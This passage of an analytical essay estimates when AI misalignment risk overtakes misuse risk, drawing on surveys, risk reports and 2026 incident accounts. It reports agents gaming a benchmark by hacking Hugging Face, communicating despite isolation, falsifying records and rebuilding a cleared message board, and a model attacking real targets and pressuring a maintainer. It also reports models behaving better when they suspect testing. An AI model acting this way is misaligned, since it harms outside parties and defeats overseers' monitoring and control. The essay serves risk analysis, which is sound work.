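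*Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's first results, gives 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. One reader objected that the figures may therefore not be probabilities of the scenarios, in which case they may be unsuitable for weighting the two columns. A panellist certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

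Unlike the Delphi study, the ninth wave gives a risk profile with three dates on each path. But it covers AI risk as a whole, and the same totals could come from misuse early and misalignment late, the reverse, or a constant mixture of the two.

The total may also leave out some misuse. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and of an AI-related one at 10%. Experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that scenario, and about 30% if progress is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of nearly every route to catastrophe, while others treated the remaining dangers as separate. If a terrorist started a pandemic with some help from a chatbot, the first group would probably attribute it to AI, but the second might attribute it to the pathogen. A takeover by a misaligned system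 would be much easier to classify. Subtracting another source's estimate of misalignment risk from the panel's total therefore doesn't give the misuse risk.

### Smaller harms

Panellists also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

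They most often expected the cause to be one of these:

- errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure
- cyberattacks
- autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, somewhat less often
- transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon, less often again.

Most cyberattacks and all deliberate weaponisation would be misuse. Errors and accidents would usually be mistakes under DeepMind's scheme, and a weapon that worked as its makers intended would be neither misuse nor misalignment. Misalignment isn't one of the leading causes, which suggests that forecasters expect misuse to cause a serious event first, though some may have counted a misaligned system under infrastructure errors or cyberattacks. The break-in by OpenAI's agents, a month after the wave closed, was both a cyberattack and a case of misalignment.

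These answers imply a much lower risk than the Delphi panel's. Multiplying 62% by one in four gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, from any kind of AI failure or misuse. The Delphi experts put the chance at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50.

Several differences could explain this. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered for the study. They could count intangible harms, and perhaps years of accumulated losses. Their figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the institute reports medians. The two surveys don't share a scale, so a crossing point based on misuse estimates from one and misalignment estimates from the other would mostly reflect who had answered.

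Cybercrime is the nearest thing in the ninth wave to a misuse curve with dates. People reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars, were:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 |

These totals include crime that involves no AI, and there is no matching forecast of losses from AI systems that act against their developers. Rapid progress raises forecast cybercrime losses in 2031 by 52%, but it multiplies the forecast chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 about twelvefold. If all misuse behaved like ordinary cybercrime, most of the extra catastrophic risk would have to come from elsewhere, and misalignment would be an obvious candidate. This is weak evidence for misalignment, because fraud is already common, and a new ability, such as designing a pathogen,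 could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse far more steeply than it raises the cost of fraud.

Some of the other questions bear on human power grabs and safeguards. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A government can slide into authoritarianism without using AI, so this is at best a loose guide to the risk of an AI-enabled coup. It does suggest that the risk of power grabs, plotted as a separate curve, wouldn't be negligible.

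The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions could make misalignment risk overtake misuse risk sooner, much as keeping strong models in-house would.

### Earlier surveys

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same 10% threshold and the same three dates. As Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over five months, with incentives to be accurate. The tournament broke catastrophic risk down by source but, like the newer panel, did not split AI risk into misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The ninth wave's figure for rapid progress now exceeds that range.

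A 2021 survey of people working on AI risk came closer to separating misalignment from misuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the researchers asked respondents about separate ways AI could go wrong, starting with a rapid jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. The median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, with about 5% in the next 50 years, and at about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Comparing scenarios can show which kind of catastrophe people expect to be more likely eventually, but not when they expect it to overtake the other.

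Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain disagreement on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views closer together. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, whereas the Delphi panel's averages for misuse and misalignment differ by less than a third. A crossing point taken from any group's average would therefore depend heavily on how many sceptics the group included.

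The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no date for loss of control either, and describes experts as divided over how likely such scenarios are and when they might happen. People could disagree about the date because they disagree about any of the report's three conditions. One person may expect AI to have the necessary abilities within a few years but see no reason for it to use them, while another may think AI already shows the inclination but is far from having the abilities. Both might give 2040, and new evidence about scheming would then change only the first person's date. Neither date would include any estimate of misuse.

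### A question that would give a crossing point

To infer a crossing point, a survey would need the same people to estimate both risks, with one threshold for catastrophe and several dates. It could ask for the chance that, by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will have killed more than 10% of people because:

- a person deliberately used an AI system against its developer's wishes
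- an AI system knowingly acted against its developer's intent
- a person or small group used AI to seize illegitimate power
- AI contributed in some other way.

Respondents would count each catastrophe once, under its main cause, and assume the safeguards they expect to be in place. The hazard crossing would fall around the first interval in which cumulative risk rises more from misalignment than from misuse. Asking the same questions for slow and rapid AI progress would show how much the crossing date depends on the pace of progress. Respondents who put the crossing between 2035 and 2050 would need to give estimates for dates in between, because that interval is long.

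The researchers would have to work out when each respondent expects misalignment risk to overtake misuse risk before taking a median. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly hazard at 1% for misuse and 2% for misalignment, a second at 3% and 2.5%, and a third at 4% and 5%. The median is 3% for misuse and 2.5% for misalignment, so misuse appears to be the larger risk. But two of the three forecasters think misalignment is larger, which readers can't tell from the published medians alone.

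A shorter version would ask directly for the year in which the misalignment hazard first exceeds the misuse hazard, and would allow "already" and "never" as answers. The crossing point would then not have to be inferred. Panellists are used to giving dates. In the eighth wave, for instance, they forecast when the rapid progress scenario would arrive, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. But the answer would not show whether a panellist expected misalignment risk to rise or misuse risk to fall, so it would be better to ask both versions.

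Neither version would be easy to score, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether a hazard of 1% was a better estimate than one of 3%. Researchers could add a question that is more likely to be resolved, such as whether misuse or misalignment will be the first to cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The answer would mostly test forecasts about moderate harms, and the order could be different for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

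## Incidents and risk assessments of existing models

By December 2026 there had been many incidents short of a catastrophe, which can test the order most writers predict for misuse and misalignment risk. AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to, and hackers and insurgents had used AI against other people. Because neither danger had produced a catastrophe, the incidents are better evidence about which appeared first than about which is now larger. Any estimate drawn from them of when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk is an inference.

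### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

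The agents were mainly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to look for clues about the scoring, but this did not improve their scores. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, and they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check their method.

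The agents did some harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one, took a limited amount of private data and made some private test data public. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

This was misalignment under DeepMind's definition because the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task. Their goal stayed close to the task, which fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment.

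The usual argument for misuse coming first assumes that a misaligned system must supply everything itself, including the goal. In the July incident, the goal came from the test, and the agents shared the rest of the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run. A misaligned group may therefore become dangerous at a lower level of individual capability than the usual argument implies.

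The agents were less skilled at hiding their activity. They falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators checked, and they seem to have been trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI's oversights did more to help them avoid detection. A team at the company had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They accidentally cleared the agents' message board, and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19.

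OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the models ran without the cyber safeguards in the company's products, and that an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The attack is therefore poor evidence about the residual risk to someone using ChatGPT, but better evidence about the residual risk inside an AI company, since these were the precautions OpenAI had in place for its research.

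### Other attacks that nobody ordered

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem that same month when it ran a single hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most striking case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

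The institute found no resulting harm. According to OpenAI, one of whose models was also involved, the institute noticed the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour. The test ran with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off, so the 8% failure rate applies to one challenge under those conditions, not to Mythos 5 in general.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed a hacking test to examine whether a model might attack a stranger because it mistook everything around it for a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes an honest misunderstanding a much less likely explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that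 they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being watched.

Four other incidents are harder to classify. They happened during hacking tests that an outside company had built for Anthropic. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If Claude believed them, its attacks were closer to what DeepMind calls a mistake than to misalignment. An outsider can't say how many of 2026's incidents were misalignment without knowing what the models believed was real.

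Agents have also attacked outsiders during work that had nothing to do with hacking. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes an investigation by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which found that OpenAI's agents had turned to hacking when they couldn't find information on public web pages. Transluce found strong evidence of this hacking from as early as March 2026, and signs that it continued until at least September 16, after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

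In June, agents broke into an Australian agency that held data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on September 10. By September 26, it had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed four more incidents in October and rated two of them critical.

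### What people have done with AI

Misuse came first in cyber, though perhaps not by much. The intrusion in which an attacker used AI for 80–90% of the work became public in November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. The gap is four months if measured to the activity that Transluce found in March. Transluce also has weaker evidence of agents hacking in November 2025, which would eliminate the gap. These intervals are shorter than the one or two years between the two dangers in *AI 2027* and in Amodei's statements. But they are intervals between the first known incidents of moderate harm, and the interval could be quite different for catastrophes.

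Many cases of misuse may have preceded the first known one. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They told her that the group had started using AI years earlier and now uses it in combat and daily operations. The interviews can't establish how many of the group's killings depended on AI. If any did, misuse has already killed people, whereas no account of the 2026 agent incidents suggests that misalignment has.

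Terrorists don't necessarily need an unusual model to help them plan an attack. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its staff viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings. Two months earlier, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) had argued that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The companies' misuse thresholds mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so a model could be quite useful to a bomber without reaching any of those thresholds.

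Other researchers doubt that AI will change terrorism much. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many predicted AI threats are still hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If they are right, terrorists' misuse of AI could keep growing without creating much risk of catastrophe, and misalignment risk would not have to rise as far to overtake misuse risk. However, a single engineered pandemic would be an exception, and past bombings and shootings are of little use for estimating how likely one is.

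The number of recorded software flaws is the closest thing to a running count of hackers' opportunities. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 new flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, the security firm that did the analysis, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

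If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws in both years, the number they exploit has about doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. This doesn't mean that AI misuse has doubled, because defenders find many of the flaws in order to fix them, and an attacker can exploit a published flaw without AI.

### Predicting the first major terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and look for what led to it. The paper traces how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen.

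Casper counts an attack as major if it kills or badly injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He chose these thresholds because some AI laws use similar ones. In Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, he predicts that the attack will probably involve either a downloadable model or a company's own model with poor safeguards. He also thinks the general routes are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government testers already focus on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

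Neither prediction has a date, so neither can be used to estimate when misalignment risk will overtake misuse risk. If Casper is right, the attacker will probably avoid the most careful companies' models, so a comparison of misuse with misalignment at Anthropic or OpenAI would leave out most of the world's misuse risk. If careless developers also build the least reliable agents, the comparison might leave out much of the world's misalignment risk too.

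The test for a major attack is much easier to meet than any of the surveys' definitions of catastrophe. An attack that killed 60 people would confirm that terrorists can do serious harm with AI, but it would be little evidence that they can kill a million.

### From small incidents to catastrophes

Comparing counts of misuse and misalignment incidents is misleading when a typical incident of one kind is more likely to escalate out of control than one of the other. The numbers in this table are invented.

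| Risk | Incidents per year | Chance that one incident becomes a catastrophe | Approximate yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Misalignment | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |

In this table, misuse is a hundred times as common as misalignment, but misalignment is twice as dangerous. The third column decides the result, and incident reports give the least information about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. That would help fill in the third column for misalignment. The UK institute's replays are a start, although they tested whether the model would attack a real person, not whether it would go further than it had.

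The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% a year, the chance of three years without one is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance is about 97%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish between these two risk levels, let alone show which of two unknown risks is larger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts write detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened and combine them with quantitative estimates.

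The yearly number of incidents would be hard to estimate, because misuse and misalignment incidents stay hidden for different reasons. A company can search its own records for misbehaving agents once it knows what to look for. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been going through roughly 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. Nobody can run such a search on a downloadable model running on a criminal's computer. The burst of misalignment incidents in 2026 may therefore be partly a result of companies looking for them. But a model that concealed its misbehaviour well would not be counted.

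Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. In July, an automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, processed a news article about OpenAI's agents escaping containment. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies the event as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred, so a count of only the monitor's incidents would exclude it.

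The events of 2026 show that capable agents will sometimes attack strangers without instructions, coordinate with one another, and continue after noting that they shouldn't. Before this, a sceptic could say that such behaviour had appeared only in staged experiments. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question until this year, when misalignment began to have new kinds of real-world impact. The incidents make it more likely that AI systems are inclined to act against people's intent, which is one of the *International AI Safety Report*'s three conditions for loss of control. They are weaker evidence on whether agents would pursue power for its own sake.

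### How Anthropic rates its own models

Risk assessments try to establish what a model could do and what would stop it, which incident counts don't show. Anthropic's assessments have changed quickly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025. They judged the risk that these models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". They noted that, until then, misuse had been the main reason the company's safety policy came into force.

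Hubinger, an internal reviewer of that assessment, later put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The two judgements are compatible because the assessment covered models that already existed, while Hubinger's estimate covers anything companies might build in the next ten years. Someone who accepted both would expect nearly all of the risk to come from later models.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers February to mid-July and rates both misuse and misalignment risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists the report's three main threats as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises how the ratings changed.

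- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings** went from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.
- **Known chemical and biological weapons** also moved up to "low", after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.
- **Automated research** stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best models had become too good for the tests.

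So Anthropic's ratings put neither misuse nor misalignment ahead. Two risks rated "low" can still differ several times over, and the report gives no point at which misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. The three threats also exclude cyberattacks, the kind of misuse with the most evidence, and including them could put misuse ahead. The ratings cover only Anthropic's own models, not the downloadable models that Casper worries about.

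Some of the report's disclosures make its misalignment rating less certain. The section headings in thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, mention a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on the models' visible reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to whoever grades it, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

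### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without their company's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very robust. The attack on Hugging Face four months later fits that conclusion fairly well, because the agents kept an unauthorised project going for days but it collapsed once OpenAI investigated.

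In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's reason matters more for the crossing point than the rating does. Limited capability keeps misalignment risk down only until somebody builds a better model, which may take a few months at the current pace. Misuse risk at Anthropic depends much more on safeguards, as the change in the weapons rating after the classifier gap shows. The company can strengthen those safeguards as its models improve. If alignment and monitoring don't improve as well, the next few models could push misalignment risk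 past misuse risk at Anthropic, even if the two were equal in August. This is an inference from METR's reasoning; METR gave no date or capability level for a crossing.

Misalignment risk could overtake misuse risk while Anthropic still rated both as low in later reports. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of misalignment risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

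## How far the crossing point moves with timelines

None of the estimates covered so far gives an explicit crossing point, so every crossing in the following table is an inference. The row on Anthropic's models relies on a METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access that METR had for its study of research speed.

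| Source | Date | Measure | Stated or inferred | Capability level | Calendar date | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Yearly hazard with safeguards | Inferred | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | September–December 2027 | AI automates AI research within months |
| Redwood Research, risk at three levels | April 2025 | Expected harm from misalignment, nearly unmitigated | Inferred, using a separate misuse figure | Labour multiplier between 3 and full automation | None | The size of misuse risk in the same unit |
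| Greenblatt, total risk | After April 2025 | Cumulative: 35% for AI takeover, about 15% for everything else | Inferred | None | None | Misuse leads at some earlier point |
| Amodei | September 2026 | When each danger begins | Inferred | A swarm that could take over the internet | March–September 2027 | Today's agents lack only the ability |
| OpenAI's thresholds | 2025–2026 | When each unmitigated risk reaches a set level | Inferred | High or Critical cyber, or High self-improvement | February or November 2026 at the earliest | OpenAI tolerates both risks equally |
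| Anthropic's thresholds | May 2025 | Same as OpenAI's | Inferred | Automating a junior researcher's work, at the earliest | None | Anthropic tolerates both risks equally |
| Saeri and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | Cumulative to September 2030 | Inferred: misuse ahead, 21% to about 17% | None | Not before September 2030 | Which risk "dangerous capabilities" belongs to |
| Karnofsky's nearcast | 2022 | Order of phases | Inferred, with misuse overtaking misalignment | AI that is transformative and aligned | None | Alignment and containment both succeed |
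| Bowman | 2024 | Order of tasks | Inferred, weakly | Broadly superhuman AI | None | Nobody solves alignment in time |
| Barak | 2026 | Trend in misalignment | No crossing | None | Possibly never | Each generation is better aligned than the last |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | Cumulative, all AI risk | No crossing | None | None | How fast AI progresses before 2030 |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | October 2026 | Residual misalignment risk at Anthropic | Inferred | A few models after those of July 2026 | None | Limited capability keeps the risk low |

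Most of the calendar dates fall between February 2026 and December 2027, but they refer to different things. OpenAI's are the earliest dates at which misalignment could have overtaken misuse. Amodei's is the date by which a dangerous swarm might exist, regardless of which risk is larger at the time. The dates in *AI 2027* come from a scenario in which AI speeds up algorithmic research fiftyfold. A numerical example can show how far such dates move when AI progress is faster or slower.

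### One capability level, many dates

Greenblatt guessed that nearly unmitigated misalignment risk is as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover at a labour multiplier of 3, and as bad as a 5% chance at 10. The calculation here is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the risk between those two points follows a straight line on logarithmic scales:

misalignment risk = 0.25% × (multiplier ÷ 3)^2.49

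The exponent is ln(20) ÷ ln(10/3), because misalignment risk grows twentyfold while the multiplier grows about 3.3-fold. The misuse risk is an invented figure in the same takeover-equivalent unit, and it is held constant. The last three columns show how many months pass between a multiplier of 3 and the crossing, each for a different doubling time of the multiplier.

| Misuse risk | Multiplier at the crossing | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
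|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 5.2 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 2% | 6.9 | 7 | 14 | 29 |

A fourfold difference in estimated misuse risk moves the crossing point only from a multiplier of 4.0 to 6.9, less than a factor of two, because misalignment risk rises steeply with capability. The date of the crossing varies much more. At 1% misuse risk, it comes 5 months after the multiplier reaches 3 if progress is fast and 19 months after if progress is slow. Someone unsure about both misuse risk and the speed of progress would have to allow for a range of 2 to 29 months after the multiplier reaches 3.

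Holding misuse risk constant puts the crossing too early, because better AI also helps attackers. If misuse risk instead started at 1% and grew in proportion to the multiplier, the crossing would move from 5.2 to 7.6. In the fast case, it would move from 5 months to 8 months.

Greenblatt's figures are for levels of capability, regardless of how long each level lasts, but terrorists have more chances to strike in two years at a given level than in six months. Slow progress would therefore raise the misuse risk at each level and push the crossing point even further away.

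### What the multiplier is now

The example starts from a multiplier of 3, so its dates depend on when AI reached that level, or will. Greenblatt's post on capability levels includes a conversion from research labour to overall progress. It assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from software, and that a shortage of computing power wastes about a quarter of the extra labour. For small multipliers, this gives

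overall speed-up = 1 + 0.3 × (multiplier − 1)

so a multiplier of 3 makes AI progress 1.6 times as fast. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he expected computing power to hold research back more as the multiplier rises, and put the speed-up at a multiplier of 10 at about 3.2.

METR's study implies that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast in October 2026. On Greenblatt's conversion that corresponds to a multiplier of 3.3, slightly above the 2.9 that a plain square-root formula gives. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much higher number from the same study. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and she reasons in three steps from a rounded doubling of overall progress:

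1. Software is only part of AI progress, and the growth of computing power has not sped up to match. Software must therefore be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Labour is only one input to software research. If it matters as much as computing power, it has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for months takes still more labour. That brings the multiplier to perhaps 10.

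Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders little evidence to check it against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each case, Greenblatt's conversion gives a multiplier of about 2.1 for an acceleration of 1.4, and at least 6 for an acceleration of 2.9, the top of METR's range.

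The multiplier has recently grown at a rate nearer the fast end of the table than the slow end. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest model made them four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought this was too high, partly because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt's estimate at the time was about 1.6. Going from 1.6 in the spring to 3.3 in October means doubling in roughly six months. The staff's reports rose from 4 in April to 12 in October, which means doubling in less than four months.

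With 1% misuse risk and a multiplier of 3.3 in October 2026, the crossing would come around February 2027 if the multiplier doubles every 6 months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every 24 months. With Cotra's multiplier of 10, the crossing has already happened at all three levels of misuse risk in the table. These dates depend on every assumption in the illustration, including the invented misuse risk. But the uncertainty about where AI is today is now large enough that the crossing could be in the past or more than a year ahead.

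The highest figures don't fit together very well. If the multiplier is 10 and Greenblatt's guess is right, unmitigated misalignment risk at Anthropic is already as bad as a 5% chance of takeover. METR judged in October that the risk from the company's July models was low, mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on automated research, although it found that those models had plausibly passed the company's early warning threshold. Models may have improved a good deal between July and October, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

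A more likely explanation is that AI has become useful for research faster than it has become dangerous. Writing code and running experiments takes different skills from deceiving a company and surviving without it. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take people years or even decades, but only at 50% reliability, and only where the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs little new thinking. At 90% reliability, he expected it to manage tasks that take hours or days. Such a system could raise the multiplier a great deal and still be bad at deception and at surviving on its own. If so, the multipliers in Greenblatt's risk estimates are too low, and misalignment overtakes misuse at a higher multiplier than the illustration gives.

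The measured multiplier could also understate progress. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's definition pointed out that an AI might be mediocre at researchers' normal work but extremely good at mass-producing training material for its successors. Progress could then take off while the multiplier was still low, though the reader thought this unlikely in the short term.

Nobody knows whether the multiplier will keep doubling at its recent rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to expect a bottleneck eventually. Doubling everything in a car factory can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced hardly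 more than one team would. A million AI researchers could run into this problem much sooner than a few hundred people do. In the illustration, the doubling time would then lengthen, which matters little if the crossing is at a multiplier of 4 but quite a lot if it is at 10 or beyond.

### When attackers need a year

In the first illustration, faster AI progress brings the crossing point closer but doesn't change which risk comes first. The order can change if some steps take the same amount of time however fast AI progresses. An attacker who wants to use a new model has to find it, learn what it can do, buy equipment and carry out the work, and faster AI development doesn't speed up most of this.

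The second illustration measures AI progress in years at today's pace, much as an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast did when he asked Greenblatt what another four or five years of progress at the current pace would produce. Suppose that models become capable enough for misalignment to be dangerous after three such years, counting from when they become capable enough for catastrophic misuse. Suppose also that attackers need one calendar year to gain and use a new capability, while a misaligned system can act immediately. Then

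misuse's lead, in years = 3 ÷ speed − 1

where speed is 1 at today's pace.

| Speed of AI progress | Misalignment becomes dangerous after | Attackers become dangerous after | Misuse's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 6 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Today's | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Double | 1.5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Triple | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| Six times | 6 months | 1 year | Misalignment leads by 6 months |

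At today's pace, attackers are ready to cause a catastrophe before misalignment becomes dangerous. Doubling the speed of AI progress cuts that lead by three-quarters, and tripling the speed removes it. If the misuse hazard is 2% a year once attackers are ready, their chance of causing a catastrophe during the lead is about 4% at today's pace but only 1% at double that pace. Pausing progress just before misalignment became dangerous would lengthen the lead, because attackers could keep catching up for as long as the pause lasted.

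Misuse's lead disappears when the speed of progress equals the gap in progress divided by the attackers' delay, so the length of the delay matters as much as the gap. For cyberattacks the delay may be only weeks. With a delay of one month, misuse would still lead by 11 months if progress ran at triple pace. Biological attacks take much longer to prepare, so very fast progress would remove misuse's lead first in biology, where most people expect misuse to do the most damage.

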